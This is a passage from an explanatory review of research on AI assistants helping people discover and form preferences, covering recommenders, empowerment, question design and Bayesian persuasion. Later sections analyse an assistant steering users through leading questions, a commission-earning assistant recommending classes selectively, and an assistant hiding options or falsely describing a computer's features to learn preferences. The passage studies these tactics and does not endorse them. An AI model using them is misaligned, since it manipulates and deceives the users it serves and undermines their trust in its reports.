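The participants had each rated more than 100 films, so they probably knew their tastes well. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), reports that recommendations influenced less experienced users more, mainly by informing them. These users can gain the most from accurate predictions but are also the least able to tell when a prediction is wrong.

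Every user received some recommendations, so the experiment cannot show whether people explore less overall with recommendations than without them. MovieLens also has nothing to sell, but Aridor and colleagues point out that a recommender that informs people can also steer them towards whatever earns its owner the most.

### Recommenders built for self-discovery

Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues proposed in 2016 that recommenders should help people with "developing, exploring, and understanding" their tastes, as quoted in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024). They called this self-actualization. *Beyond the top-N* (2018) turned the idea into algorithms that add four lists to the usual list of best matches, so that both the system and the user learn more about the user. *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* describes a planned experiment on such a system.

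Evidence that these designs work is limited. *Reading news with a purpose* found that people intended to read different articles depending on whether their goal was to broaden their horizons or to discover the unexplored. *Validation of the EDUSS Framework for Self-Actualization Based on Transparent User Models* (Guesmi, Siepmann and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study of systems that show users the profiles built about them, concluded that the approach could help "to a certain extent". More than half the users of LuckyFind, a recommender of surprising health articles, changed their preferences afterwards, some finding new interests and others dropping topics they no longer wanted.

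Newer systems make suggestions in conversation or as part of another activity. *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that talking to a language model about music helped people understand their own taste. In *Beyond Serendipity* (2026), people talked about music with one of two chat agents. Those whose agent had definite tastes felt that their interests had widened more than those whose agent had none did, and people criticised the agent without tastes as "accommodating". But people differed in how similar they wanted the agent's tastes to be to their own.

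*RecField* (2026) put film recommendations in a tool for organising a film collection. People who had recommendations added a higher proportion of unwatched films to their favourites than people who used the tool without them, and rated each film they added as doing more to broaden their preferences. People without recommendations found the tool slightly easier to use.

These findings come mostly from what people said or did during the study. Someone may feel that their interests have broadened without making better choices later. For a harder test, researchers could take the recommender away after some months and compare its users' choices with those of people who had never had it.

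### Whether finding out matters in itself

Suppose two diners eat at the same restaurant every Friday, one because an assistant correctly predicted they would like it, the other because they found it after months of trying places. If only the meals count, the first is better off. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, gives a reason to count more than the meals. On its account, authenticity requires self-understanding and "volitional alignment", which concerns whether people's desires fit the desires they want to have.

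Recommenders can do harm because they rely on behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people want to want. Someone who watches celebrity gossip at midnight may wish they didn't, but their viewing record looks the same either way. The paper adds that if our past decisions help make us who we are, so do the recommendations that led to them. But it also argues that recommendations can aid self-understanding, since an unexpected suggestion may lead someone to ask whether it suits them. It therefore favours recommenders that people can control and that explain their suggestions.

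This argument does not support making people find everything out unaided, and it matters more for some choices than others. A person may care about forming their own taste in music but be happy for an assistant to choose their washing powder.

People also disagree about how much an assistant should do for them. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant to predict these preferences, including when to interrupt and whether to ask before acting. It learned general patterns from 1,000 simulated people, then adapted to each real user through their feedback. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose as the assistant adapted. These ratings show that people liked the assistant's behaviour, which they may do without learning anything about themselves.

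### Keeping options open

An assistant may be able to help without predicting what a person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the assistant increase the person's control over their surroundings, which researchers call empowerment. For example, clearing boxes out of a corridor helps the person reach whichever door they are heading for.

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. They measure how much the person's current action reveals about the state of the world at some later time:

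log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)]

If the diner is equally likely to request any of four restaurants and the assistant books whichever they name, the request raises the probability of the right booking from 25 to 100 per cent, a factor of four, or two bits. If the assistant books the Italian restaurant whatever the diner says, the request gives no information about the booking and the score is zero. Neural networks learn from experience to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities, which the assistant receives as its reward.

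Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this measure and what people want. When the assistant gives enough weight to the distant future,

√empowerment ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward

where e is about 2.72 and β is the reliability of a noisily optimal person. Raising empowerment therefore raises a floor under the average reward. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The average is taken over those goals, so it does not guarantee that any particular person does better. It also assumes a person who acts on their true reward, which a learner does not yet know.

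In one test, a simulated person walked across a grid to a goal while the assistant moved blocks. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as the 2020 method but learned more slowly. With five or more, the new method did much better, and the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. The simulated person had learned to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

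| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's reward | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred the person's reward was about as good as a random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third. A comparison with such a weak baseline does not show that inferring goals is hopeless. Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant, which also infers goals, helped real players, whereas Myers and colleagues tested only simulated ones.

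Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having one for that reason. An assistant must also know whose options to widen, because giving one person more control can leave another with less. The same method with the sign reversed would train an assistant to reduce someone's control.

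The 2024 measure depends on how the person actually behaves, which causes another problem when they are still learning what they want. A diner who picks between two restaurants at random scores one bit. If they come to prefer one and choose it 90 per cent of the time, the score falls to 0.47 bits, and if they always choose it, the score is zero. An assistant trained on this measure would get less reward as the diner made up their mind, and would gain nothing from keeping the second restaurant available to a diner who had given up on it too soon.

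A measure that counted every option the person could take, used or not, would avoid this problem. In the 20-evening example, it would keep the second restaurant available. That is worth 19 good evenings to a diner who notices that the prediction was wrong, but nothing to one who finds the first restaurant tolerable and so never tries the second.

### When each policy is better

Choosing for the person works best when they have few occasions ahead or many options. In the simplest version of the example, someone who tries both restaurants spends one evening at the one they like less, so an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time does as well over five evenings and better over fewer. With ten restaurants and 20 evenings, someone who tries them all spends only 11 evenings at their favourite, so an assistant that picked the favourite more than 55 per cent of the time would do better. Predicting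 also works better when meals at the same restaurant vary, unless the person is patient enough to try each place several times.

Suggesting an option and leaving the person free to switch is better than having them try both when they can quickly recognise a bad match. If they notice a wrong suggestion with probability s, their average total over 20 evenings is 16 + 3.8s. This exceeds the 19 from trying both only when s is above about 79 per cent. People can probably recognise a boring film this reliably, but they are less likely to recognise an unsuitable mattress or career, because they may have nothing to compare it with.

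If people settle for tolerable options, the assistant should arrange a comparison even when its first suggestion seems to have gone well. Booking the other restaurant on the second evening wastes an evening 80 per cent of the time and gains 19 evenings the other 20 per cent, an average gain of three evenings. The comparison is worthwhile unless the assistant is more than 95 per cent sure of its prediction. Chan and colleagues' simulated assistants likewise learned to let people sample the options before settling on one.

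Trying both options is more worthwhile when what people learn applies elsewhere. Over only three evenings, following the prediction gives an average of 2.4 good ones, and trying both gives two. But suppose that by trying both, the diner learns that they like spicy food, and this also tells them which of two cookery courses to take for three evenings. They then get three good evenings on the course, whereas a second prediction with the same accuracy would give an average of 2.4. In total, trying both gives five good evenings, and following the predictions gives an average of 4.8.

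Keeping options open is most useful when the assistant has little basis for prediction and the person can already judge the options, or will be able to by the time they choose. It also limits the damage from a wrong prediction, so an assistant can combine it with any other policy. It helps least when someone has to commit before they can try anything. A person deciding whether to emigrate may be able to visit briefly but not to try living there, so reports from people like them may be their best evidence.

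## How should an assistant ask when answers take shape in the asking?

Besides predicting what someone will like or letting them try things, an assistant can ask them what they want. Researchers call this preference elicitation, and its standard theory assumes that the person already has the answers.

### Choosing the most informative question

The assistant keeps a probability distribution over the preference parameter θ. It asks a question x, hears an answer y and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Its remaining uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy H of that distribution, which is 0 when the assistant is certain. The usual rule is to ask whatever should remove the most uncertainty:

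expected information gain(x) = H[p(θ)] − average over answers y of H[p(θ | y, x)]

Suppose a kitchen fitter thinks a customer is equally likely to prefer matt or gloss cupboard doors, and that customers report their preference correctly 90 per cent of the time. The fitter's uncertainty is 1 bit before asking and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the question gains 0.53 bits. An equivalent formula starts from the answers:

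expected information gain(x) = H[p(y | x)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, x)]

A good question is therefore one whose answer the assistant cannot predict now but could predict if it knew θ. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *BED-LLM* to choose questions for language models playing 20 Questions, where the model has to guess whom the other player has in mind. Their example is a game in which the model already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century.

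| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the model knew who it was | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer to the heavy metal question is hard to predict, but the question is useless because knowing who the man is would hardly help anyone answer it. Choosing questions by this score raised the models' success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over letting them pick their own.

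*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) instead scores a question by its expected value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the assistant's best recommendation on average. If the fitter stocks only matt doors, asking about gloss still gains 0.53 bits but has no value by this score, because the answer can't change the recommendation. The assistant can stop asking when no remaining question would improve the recommendation enough to justify the person's time. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) also requires that people can answer the question reliably.

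### When the question supplies the criterion

Both scores assume that asking does not change θ, and Choudhury and colleagues state this explicitly. The assumption holds in 20 Questions, where the other player has a fixed person in mind, but it fails for a customer who has never thought about cupboard doors.

Suppose the fitter asks this customer, "Would you like doors that hide fingerprints?" Matt doors do this better, so when the customer says yes, the fitter's probability that they prefer matt rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If the fitter had instead asked, "Would you like doors that brighten a dark room?", which gloss doors do better, the same customer might well have said yes again, leaving the fitter 90 per cent sure that they prefer gloss. Each question supplied the criterion the customer used to answer it. The answer therefore depended only on which question the fitter asked and gave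 no information about any earlier preference, although the fitter's update implies a gain of 0.53 bits.

Question order causes a separate problem. Suppose 80 per cent of customers say yes to the fingerprint question when it comes first, but only 40 per cent do when it follows the brightness question, because by then many have settled on gloss. In the standard theory, each answer depends only on θ and the question, so the share who say yes should be the same in either order, and no distribution over θ can produce both figures.

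An obvious repair, letting each question change θ and having the assistant reduce its uncertainty about what the person wants at the end, rewards leading questions. A loaded question that would make 95 per cent of undecided customers want matt cuts the fitter's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29 bits before the customer answers. A fair question leaves 0.47 bits even after the answer. Elicitation theory needs more than a measure of uncertainty to tell learning a preference from causing one.

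### Asking, showing and explaining

Sometimes a person cannot answer because they don't know enough about the subject. Saracay and colleagues give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects what ground the boots can handle. Asking this shopper what lug depth they want is pointless. Their model, CoPref, borrows a distinction from the economics of information and sorts a product's features into three types:

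- Search features, such as price or size, are ones the person can simply be asked about.
- Experience features, such as the look of a neckline, require the person to see examples before they know what they like.
- Credence features, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, require a technical explanation.

The person starts with preferences about a few features, and gains a preference about another feature whenever the assistant mentions it in a way that suits that type of feature. Questions work only for search features, and examples and explanations work for those too.

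To check the model, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an assistant's help. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Of those who asked for examples, 85 per cent then stated a preference, as did 75 per cent of those who asked for an explanation. People differed in which features they could answer about, and everybody gave the same type of response only for gender. An assistant therefore cannot work from a fixed list of features to explain.

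The study was small, and most participants were probably under 30. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference. They also chose the examples shown to everyone who asked for examples of a feature. Someone who sees three crew necks and one roll neck may conclude that they like crew necks, and the study cannot show whether other examples would have led the same people to different answers.

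### A benchmark with shoppers who know little

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an assistant helps simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper is modelled on a real person, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The pair succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

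Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, and 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 per cent in any of the three categories when they had to help shoppers form preferences. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0 per cent when shoppers could answer every question, and 27.7 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations. Newer models have since replaced these five, so the scores are a poor guide to what assistants can do now. The differences between conditions are more useful because the same models did the searching in each.

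In the transcripts, the models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but typically explained nothing. They often described examples using only the features the shopper had already mentioned, so the shopper learned nothing new. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Shoppers with full information also chose better from the final list than the assistants did.

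The benchmark assigns features to types crudely, using purchase history, so a feature that a shopper rarely sought out counts as one that needs explaining. For books, this put the author's name among the credence features for all 100 shoppers, though few readers need a technical explanation to know which authors they like. A language model also decided which features each question was about, and it was right only 74 per cent of the time, so the benchmark sometimes recorded that an assistant had not asked about a feature when it had.

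Although Saracay and colleagues describe their shoppers as constructing preferences, the target item is fixed before the conversation starts and determines what the shopper will prefer on every feature. Examples and explanations only reveal these preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that shoppers never revise a preference once they have it. CoPref therefore models shoppers who need help discovering their preferences. A leading question cannot mislead these shoppers, and the order of questions does not affect what they eventually want. The benchmark can measure whether an assistant teaches shoppers enough, but it cannot detect whether the assistant steers their preferences.

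*AcCoRD* (2026) goes slightly further in simulated shopping and travel booking. Some of its preferences form only when the assistant mentions a relevant fact, as when a runner wants carbon-fibre plates after hearing that a shoe has them. Others turn out to be impossible to meet, and the person falls back on an alternative. Five models did worst on these two kinds, and even the best model met all of a person's preferences less than 30 per cent of the time. Instructing the models to reason about their uncertainty did not help. But the benchmark's designers wrote the triggered preferences and the fallbacks in advance, so here too the assistant affects whether a preference appears, not what it is.

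### Criteria that change while people judge

People who know their subject well also change their minds as they see examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners use a tool for checking a language model's output. In the standard task, the model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Participants chose criteria and marked outputs good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

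The researchers found that participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but worked out their criteria by marking. They called this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

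One person twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. The students who priced an unpleasant sound also seemed to treat their first answer as a precedent. People may therefore answer consistently because they remember what they said, not because they still agree with it.

Drift is a particular problem for methods that narrow down possibilities. Choudhury and colleagues' method discards every candidate for θ that conflicts with an earlier answer. This makes sense in 20 Questions, but it would have ruled out the standard the two participants eventually adopted for proper nouns.

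Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. Their study, with nine people working for up to 40 minutes, was too small and short to confirm this. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts and ordinary users also adjusted their criteria after seeing outputs, and asks whether this was real drift or a reaction to those particular outputs. The distinction matters to an assistant because, if people are reacting to the examples, whoever picks the examples influences the criteria.

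More recent tools are designed on the assumption that drift will happen. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a system that derives scoring rules from how people judge examples, so they don't have to write the rules first. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing assistant that works out ways a draft could vary, such as in warmth, and offers a control for each. This may help a writer recognise a preference they could not have named. But a control for making a message less deferential also suggests that deference is something to worry about, much as the fitter's question suggested that fingerprints were.

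### What answering does to people

Questions can also affect how carefully people check the answers that follow. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

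| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, answers with an error | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also accepted more wrong answers. They were more likely to accept an error in the part of the decision a question had covered (60 per cent) than in the part it had not (43 per cent). Someone who tells the assistant they want to install the lock themselves, and sees that the answer respects this, may not look at the delivery date.

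The two groups also differed because the researchers chose a preference at random whenever the assistant had not asked about it, so some people in the first group probably rejected answers that did not suit them. This could explain much of the difference for correct answers, but it cannot easily explain why people missed errors more often in the parts they had been asked about, since everyone in that comparison had answered questions.

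Reading an answer back to the person is also a weak check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object in 91 per cent of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. They had little at stake, and 40 per cent showed some awareness of the swaps, so people would probably notice more readily if an assistant got their kitchen wrong. Still, a person who agrees that they asked for matt doors may be accepting the assistant's record without consulting their own view.

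### Making preference formation the target

If every way of asking influences people somewhat, an assistant could aim for acceptable influence instead of none. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers align the process by which preferences form. They treat preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Their model tracks the state of the world and the person's preferences θ_t and beliefs, all of which change in response to what the assistant does and how it presents information and asks for input.

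The assistant tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole course of events, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the assistant creates between the layers, such as between a momentary want and a lasting value.
- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back with the preferences they end up with, does not much regret what happened.
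- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences move compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened with minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect their preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the assistant to keep more options open when it is less sure what the person wants.

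For bounded influence, the formula is

sum over t of distance(average θ_t with the assistant, average θ_t with the baseline) ≤ B

where B is the total influence allowed, and a second limit applies to each step. In the kitchen example, the baseline might be a customer who chose from a printed list of advantages and disadvantages.

Unlike CoPref, this model can represent a leading question as a harm, but whether the constraints would catch one depends on details that Kanwal and Tran leave open. The averages in the formula can hide influence. For example, a preference for matt could be scored as +1, one for gloss as −1 and indifference as 0. If the fitter tosses a coin to decide which leading question to ask, half of the undecided customers end up at +1 and half at −1. The average is still 0, so the formula shows no influence, although every one of these customers' preferences changed. Comparing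 the whole spread of outcomes would fix this.

Reflective endorsement has a deeper problem, because the person judges the outcome with preferences that the assistant helped form. A customer whom the fitter talked into matt doors will probably endorse them. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this, but it needs a baseline, and its verdict depends on which one is chosen. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is the wrong baseline where existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also say that their five constraints are one possible set, and that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. Epistemic integrity doesn't rule out the fingerprint question either, because matt doors do hide fingerprints.

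The assistant cannot observe θ_t and has to infer it from behaviour and answers, so checking whether a question changed someone's preferences may require asking another question. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the proposal on people. They suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so most would not apply to a kitchen fitter but would apply to an assistant that advises someone daily for years.

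### What a good questioner would do

A good questioner would let people say that they don't know or don't care, as the sweater study did, and would treat "I don't know" as a request for examples or an explanation. Its examples would differ in several ways, and it would describe features the person has not mentioned. Before asking for a choice, it would name considerations on each side. Zheng and colleagues partly did this in their questions, giving an advantage and a disadvantage for each option.

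Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. Shankar and colleagues' participants could not have done this well before seeing some outputs, so it might be better to show people a few varied examples, ask for their criteria, and then invite them to revise their earlier answers. The assistant should give old answers less weight when newer ones conflict with them, and tell the person which requirements it has not checked.

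The best kind of question also depends on how much people already know. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people recommender conversations at different stages. Participants favoured questions about general features early on and comparisons between particular items later. This seems to conflict with CoPref, where novices need examples first, but Xia and colleagues' work centres on films, and most people can name a genre they like without help. People may also differ in how they want an assistant to ask. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that participants began to develop preferences about this as they gained experience.

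Satisfaction and acceptance are poor tests of a questioner, given Zheng and colleagues' results. A better test would randomly vary things that should not matter, such as question order or the choice of examples. If 60 per cent of customers choose matt when the fingerprint question comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, then at least a fifth of customers would have chosen differently in the other order. A study with about 100 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large.

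But an assistant that talked everyone into matt doors would pass this test, because the order of its questions would make no difference. The experiment therefore needs another group, whom the assistant asks nothing, to live with sample doors of both kinds for a few weeks before choosing. If the assistant asks its questions well, its customers should choose in roughly the same proportions as this group. They should also give similar answers months later to differently worded questions, and notice an error that the researchers have planted in their final purchase order. Simulated shoppers could make such tests cheaper, but their preferences would have to shift with the order of questions as real people's do, and nobody has yet measured those shifts for most of the choices that assistants help with.

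## What should an assistant tell someone who is still learning?

An assistant that has asked good questions, or has records of many similar people, may know things about a person's tastes that the person hasn't yet discovered. It then has to decide how much to tell them. Economists study this decision as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what information to reveal to influence a rational receiver's decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers can be applied to an assistant advising someone about a pottery class.

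### A recommendation that is right half the time

A woman thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she would enjoy a pottery class. A class she enjoys is worth +1 to her and one she dislikes is worth −1, so she joins only if she thinks the probability is at least 0.5. The studio's assistant can predict perfectly whether she would enjoy the class, and it earns a commission if she joins. What it tells her can change her estimate, but not whether she would enjoy the class.

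If the assistant stays silent, she never joins. If it always tells the truth, she joins 30 per cent of the time. It can do better by announcing a rule in advance and keeping to it. The rule is to recommend the class whenever she would enjoy it, and also in 3/7 of the cases where she would not. She then gets a recommendation with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of these recommendations are right, so after hearing one she puts the probability that it is right at 0.5. She joins because, in the model, she does so whenever the two choices are equally good. Following the advice is rational even though she knows the rule and that the assistant chose it to get her to sign up. But on average she gains nothing, because the 0.3 she gains from classes she enjoys cancels the 0.3 she loses from classes she dislikes.

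Bayes' rule requires only that her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to the one she started with. Here there is a 40 per cent chance that she ends up certain she would dislike the class, and a 60 per cent chance that she ends up at 0.5. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, her starting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any spread of beliefs that meets this condition. The studio's assistant aims to get her belief to 0.5 or above as often as possible. It therefore never raises her belief above 0.5, and when it can't get her to 0.5, it lets her belief fall to 0.

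An assistant that cared about her a little would do the same. Suppose it counts its commission as 1 and multiplies her payoff by k. Recommending a class she would dislike is then worth 1 − k to it, so it follows the studio's rule for any k below 1. Even at k = 0.9, she gains nothing on average. Once k passes 1, it tells her the whole truth.

The result also depends on the assistant keeping to its rule. If it could say whatever it liked each time, it would always recommend the class, and she would ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that law, reputation or publicly visible tests can hold a sender to a rule. They also prove that a sender who can't commit to a rule never gains more than one who can, so no way of communicating with this woman could produce a sign-up rate above 60 per cent.

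### Why an assistant that shares her aims tells all

Suppose the woman has her own assistant, whose reward is her payoff. It tells her the truth, so she joins only when she would enjoy the class, and she gains 0.3 on average.

Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, credit the general result to the statistician David Blackwell. Whatever rule an assistant might use to turn the facts into a message, a person who had all the facts could apply the same rule and act on the result. They would do just as well as with the message, and they might do better:

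average of (best payoff given the facts) ≥ average of (best payoff given the message)

This is close to Good's theorem about free information, which underlies the off-switch argument. The theorem requires people to make the best use of what they know, not to know their own tastes, so it covers a person who is still learning. But it also assumes that the assistant can pass on everything it knows, and that the person can take it all in without effort, mistakes or distress.

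### When a loyal assistant hides something

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, 2025) study assistance games in which neither the person nor the assistant sees everything. An assistant interferes with observations when it picks an action that leaves the person with less information than another action that has the same effect on the world. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the person's goals might do this.

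One reason to hide information is to signal what the assistant knows. In the paper's example, a person asks a computer assistant which versions of a program they can install. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with the other software on the machine. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the ones that won't work, so the person can safely pick any that remain.

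Someone who knew that the assistant did this would learn more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish single actions from whole policies. They prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. If the assistant can talk freely to the person, or knows nothing that the person doesn't, it also doesn't need to take any single action that interferes.

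A class-finding app could similarly remove the classes it predicts its user would dislike. Removing options works in the software example because the assistant is right about which versions are compatible. If the app wrongly predicted that its user would dislike pottery, she would never see the class and so never discover the mistake. Listing the class with a low predicted rating would give her the same information and leave her free to try it.

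A second reason to mislead someone is to learn their preferences. Suppose a person choosing between two computers for a job cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics chips and a little about who made its main processor. Neither computer has graphics chips today, so if the assistant described them honestly, the person's choice would reveal only the minor preference. If the assistant falsely said that one had graphics chips, it would learn the major preference and could use it when scheduling later jobs. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to do this if it and the person can communicate freely in both directions.

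People who are still learning may be unable to state their preferences even when the assistant asks. But the trick would work badly on them too, because their choice would show only their current guess. They might also learn the wrong lesson from the result. For example, someone who wrongly believed they had used graphics chips and was pleased with how the job went would credit the chips.

The remaining reason is to spare someone who makes mistakes. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader knows that the better setting is worth 4 on average. If the person is noisily optimal, the formula for their choices gives these average payoffs:

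| Reliability of the person (β) | Short summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

At β = 1, the reader of the summary chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time. The reader of the manual is almost always right when 7 is at stake, but only 73 per cent of the time when 1 is at stake. At β = 0.5, the manual is better because it prevents more of the high-stakes mistakes. Hiding the details therefore helps only the more reliable person (β = 1) in this example, and only because the formula makes errors depend on the stakes. If people made mistakes equally often whatever the stakes, the two documents would be equally good.

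Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The person saw the first number for every product, and the assistant saw the second for some of them. The assistant could hide products from the person. When it saw none of the second numbers, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. When it saw two of them and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for the person. When the person chose more reliably, they did better if the assistant hid fewer products.

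None of this has to leave people with false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with more uncertainty, so they call the behaviour interference rather than deception. But someone with a new assistant doesn't know its policy, and might mistake a shortened list for a complete one.

### Limited attention and unwelcome news

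Reading takes effort, so people may ignore part of what an assistant tells them. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) proves that giving such people full information is always best for their decisions only when a single issue is involved. With several issues, leaving some information out can direct their attention to the rest.

Suppose a description of the teacher would improve the woman's decision by 0.3 on average, and reading it would take effort worth 0.2. The timetable would improve her decision by 0.2 and take effort worth 0.05. Either might be enough to rule the class out, so both together would improve the decision by only 0.35. If she has both, she reads only the timetable, which leaves her 0.15 better off after effort, compared with 0.10 for the description alone or for both. If the assistant gives her only the description, she reads it and makes a better decision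 than she would with the timetable, but she is only 0.10 better off after effort.

Withholding the timetable is an improvement only if the assistant doesn't count her effort, as Lipnowski and colleagues assume. If the shared reward in an assistance game included her effort, the assistant would offer her both and let her choose. It might still have reason to ignore her effort, for instance if she underestimates how much the description would help her. In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the same three economists work out which information a person will willingly read in full.

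News can also be unpleasant in itself. Lipnowski and Mathevet give the example of someone about to present slides that may contain embarrassing errors, who would rather not know about them without a computer to fix them. In their medical example, a patient wants to hear good news but not bad news that nobody can do anything about. The doctor can't just keep quiet about bad news, because the patient would guess it from the silence. The best policy is to recommend "no treatment" only to healthy patients, but sometimes to recommend a drastic measure, such as never smoking again, to healthy patients too, so that anyone who receives the drastic recommendation can still hope to be healthy.

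Other people dislike changing their minds. Suppose the woman has to estimate her chance of enjoying pottery, which she now puts at 0.3, and loses the square of her error plus w times the distance that any news moves her belief. If the assistant tells her the truth, she makes no error, but her belief moves by 0.7 with probability 0.3 and by 0.3 with probability 0.7, for an average loss of 0.42w. If it tells her nothing, her average loss from error is 0.21. The assistant should therefore tell her everything if w is below one half and otherwise nothing. Lipnowski and Mathevet find that the best policy for this kind of discomfort is always all or nothing. In the published version (2018), they also conclude that people who struggle with temptation should not know what they are missing.

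An assistant that learns preferences from behaviour may not be able to tell which kind of person it is helping. *The supply of information by a concerned expert* shows that economists' usual utility functions, which are based on people's choices, cannot determine how much to tell someone whose beliefs affect their well-being.

### Getting a short-sighted person to try something

Suppose the pottery course has ten classes, and the first will show the woman whether she enjoys them. If she does, she gains 1 from each of the ten. If she doesn't, she loses 1 and leaves. Trying is therefore worth

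0.3 × 10 − 0.7 = 2.3

A short-sighted person considers only the first class, which is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and declines. Economists call the problem of getting people to make worthwhile trials "incentivised exploration". They usually study a crowd in which each person chooses once and later people benefit from what earlier people found out. If ten people with identical tastes could each take one class, the first would lose 0.4 on average and the other nine would gain 2.7 between them, for the same total of 2.3.

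An assistant can get more people to try something by being selective about what it says. Suppose that, for half of all women like her, it can predict perfectly whether they will enjoy pottery, and that it knows no more than she does about the rest. A candid assistant would tell each woman what it knows, or that it doesn't know. The 15 per cent who it knows will enjoy pottery would take all ten classes, and everyone else would decline.

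A selective assistant says "try it" to that 15 per cent and to three-quarters of the women it cannot predict, who make up 37.5 per cent of the total. Exactly half of the women who hear this will enjoy the class, so even short-sighted women go once, and those who enjoy it stay. The average gains over the whole course are as follows.

| What the assistant does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 |
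| Tells each woman all it knows | 1.50 |
| Says "try it" selectively | 2.36 |
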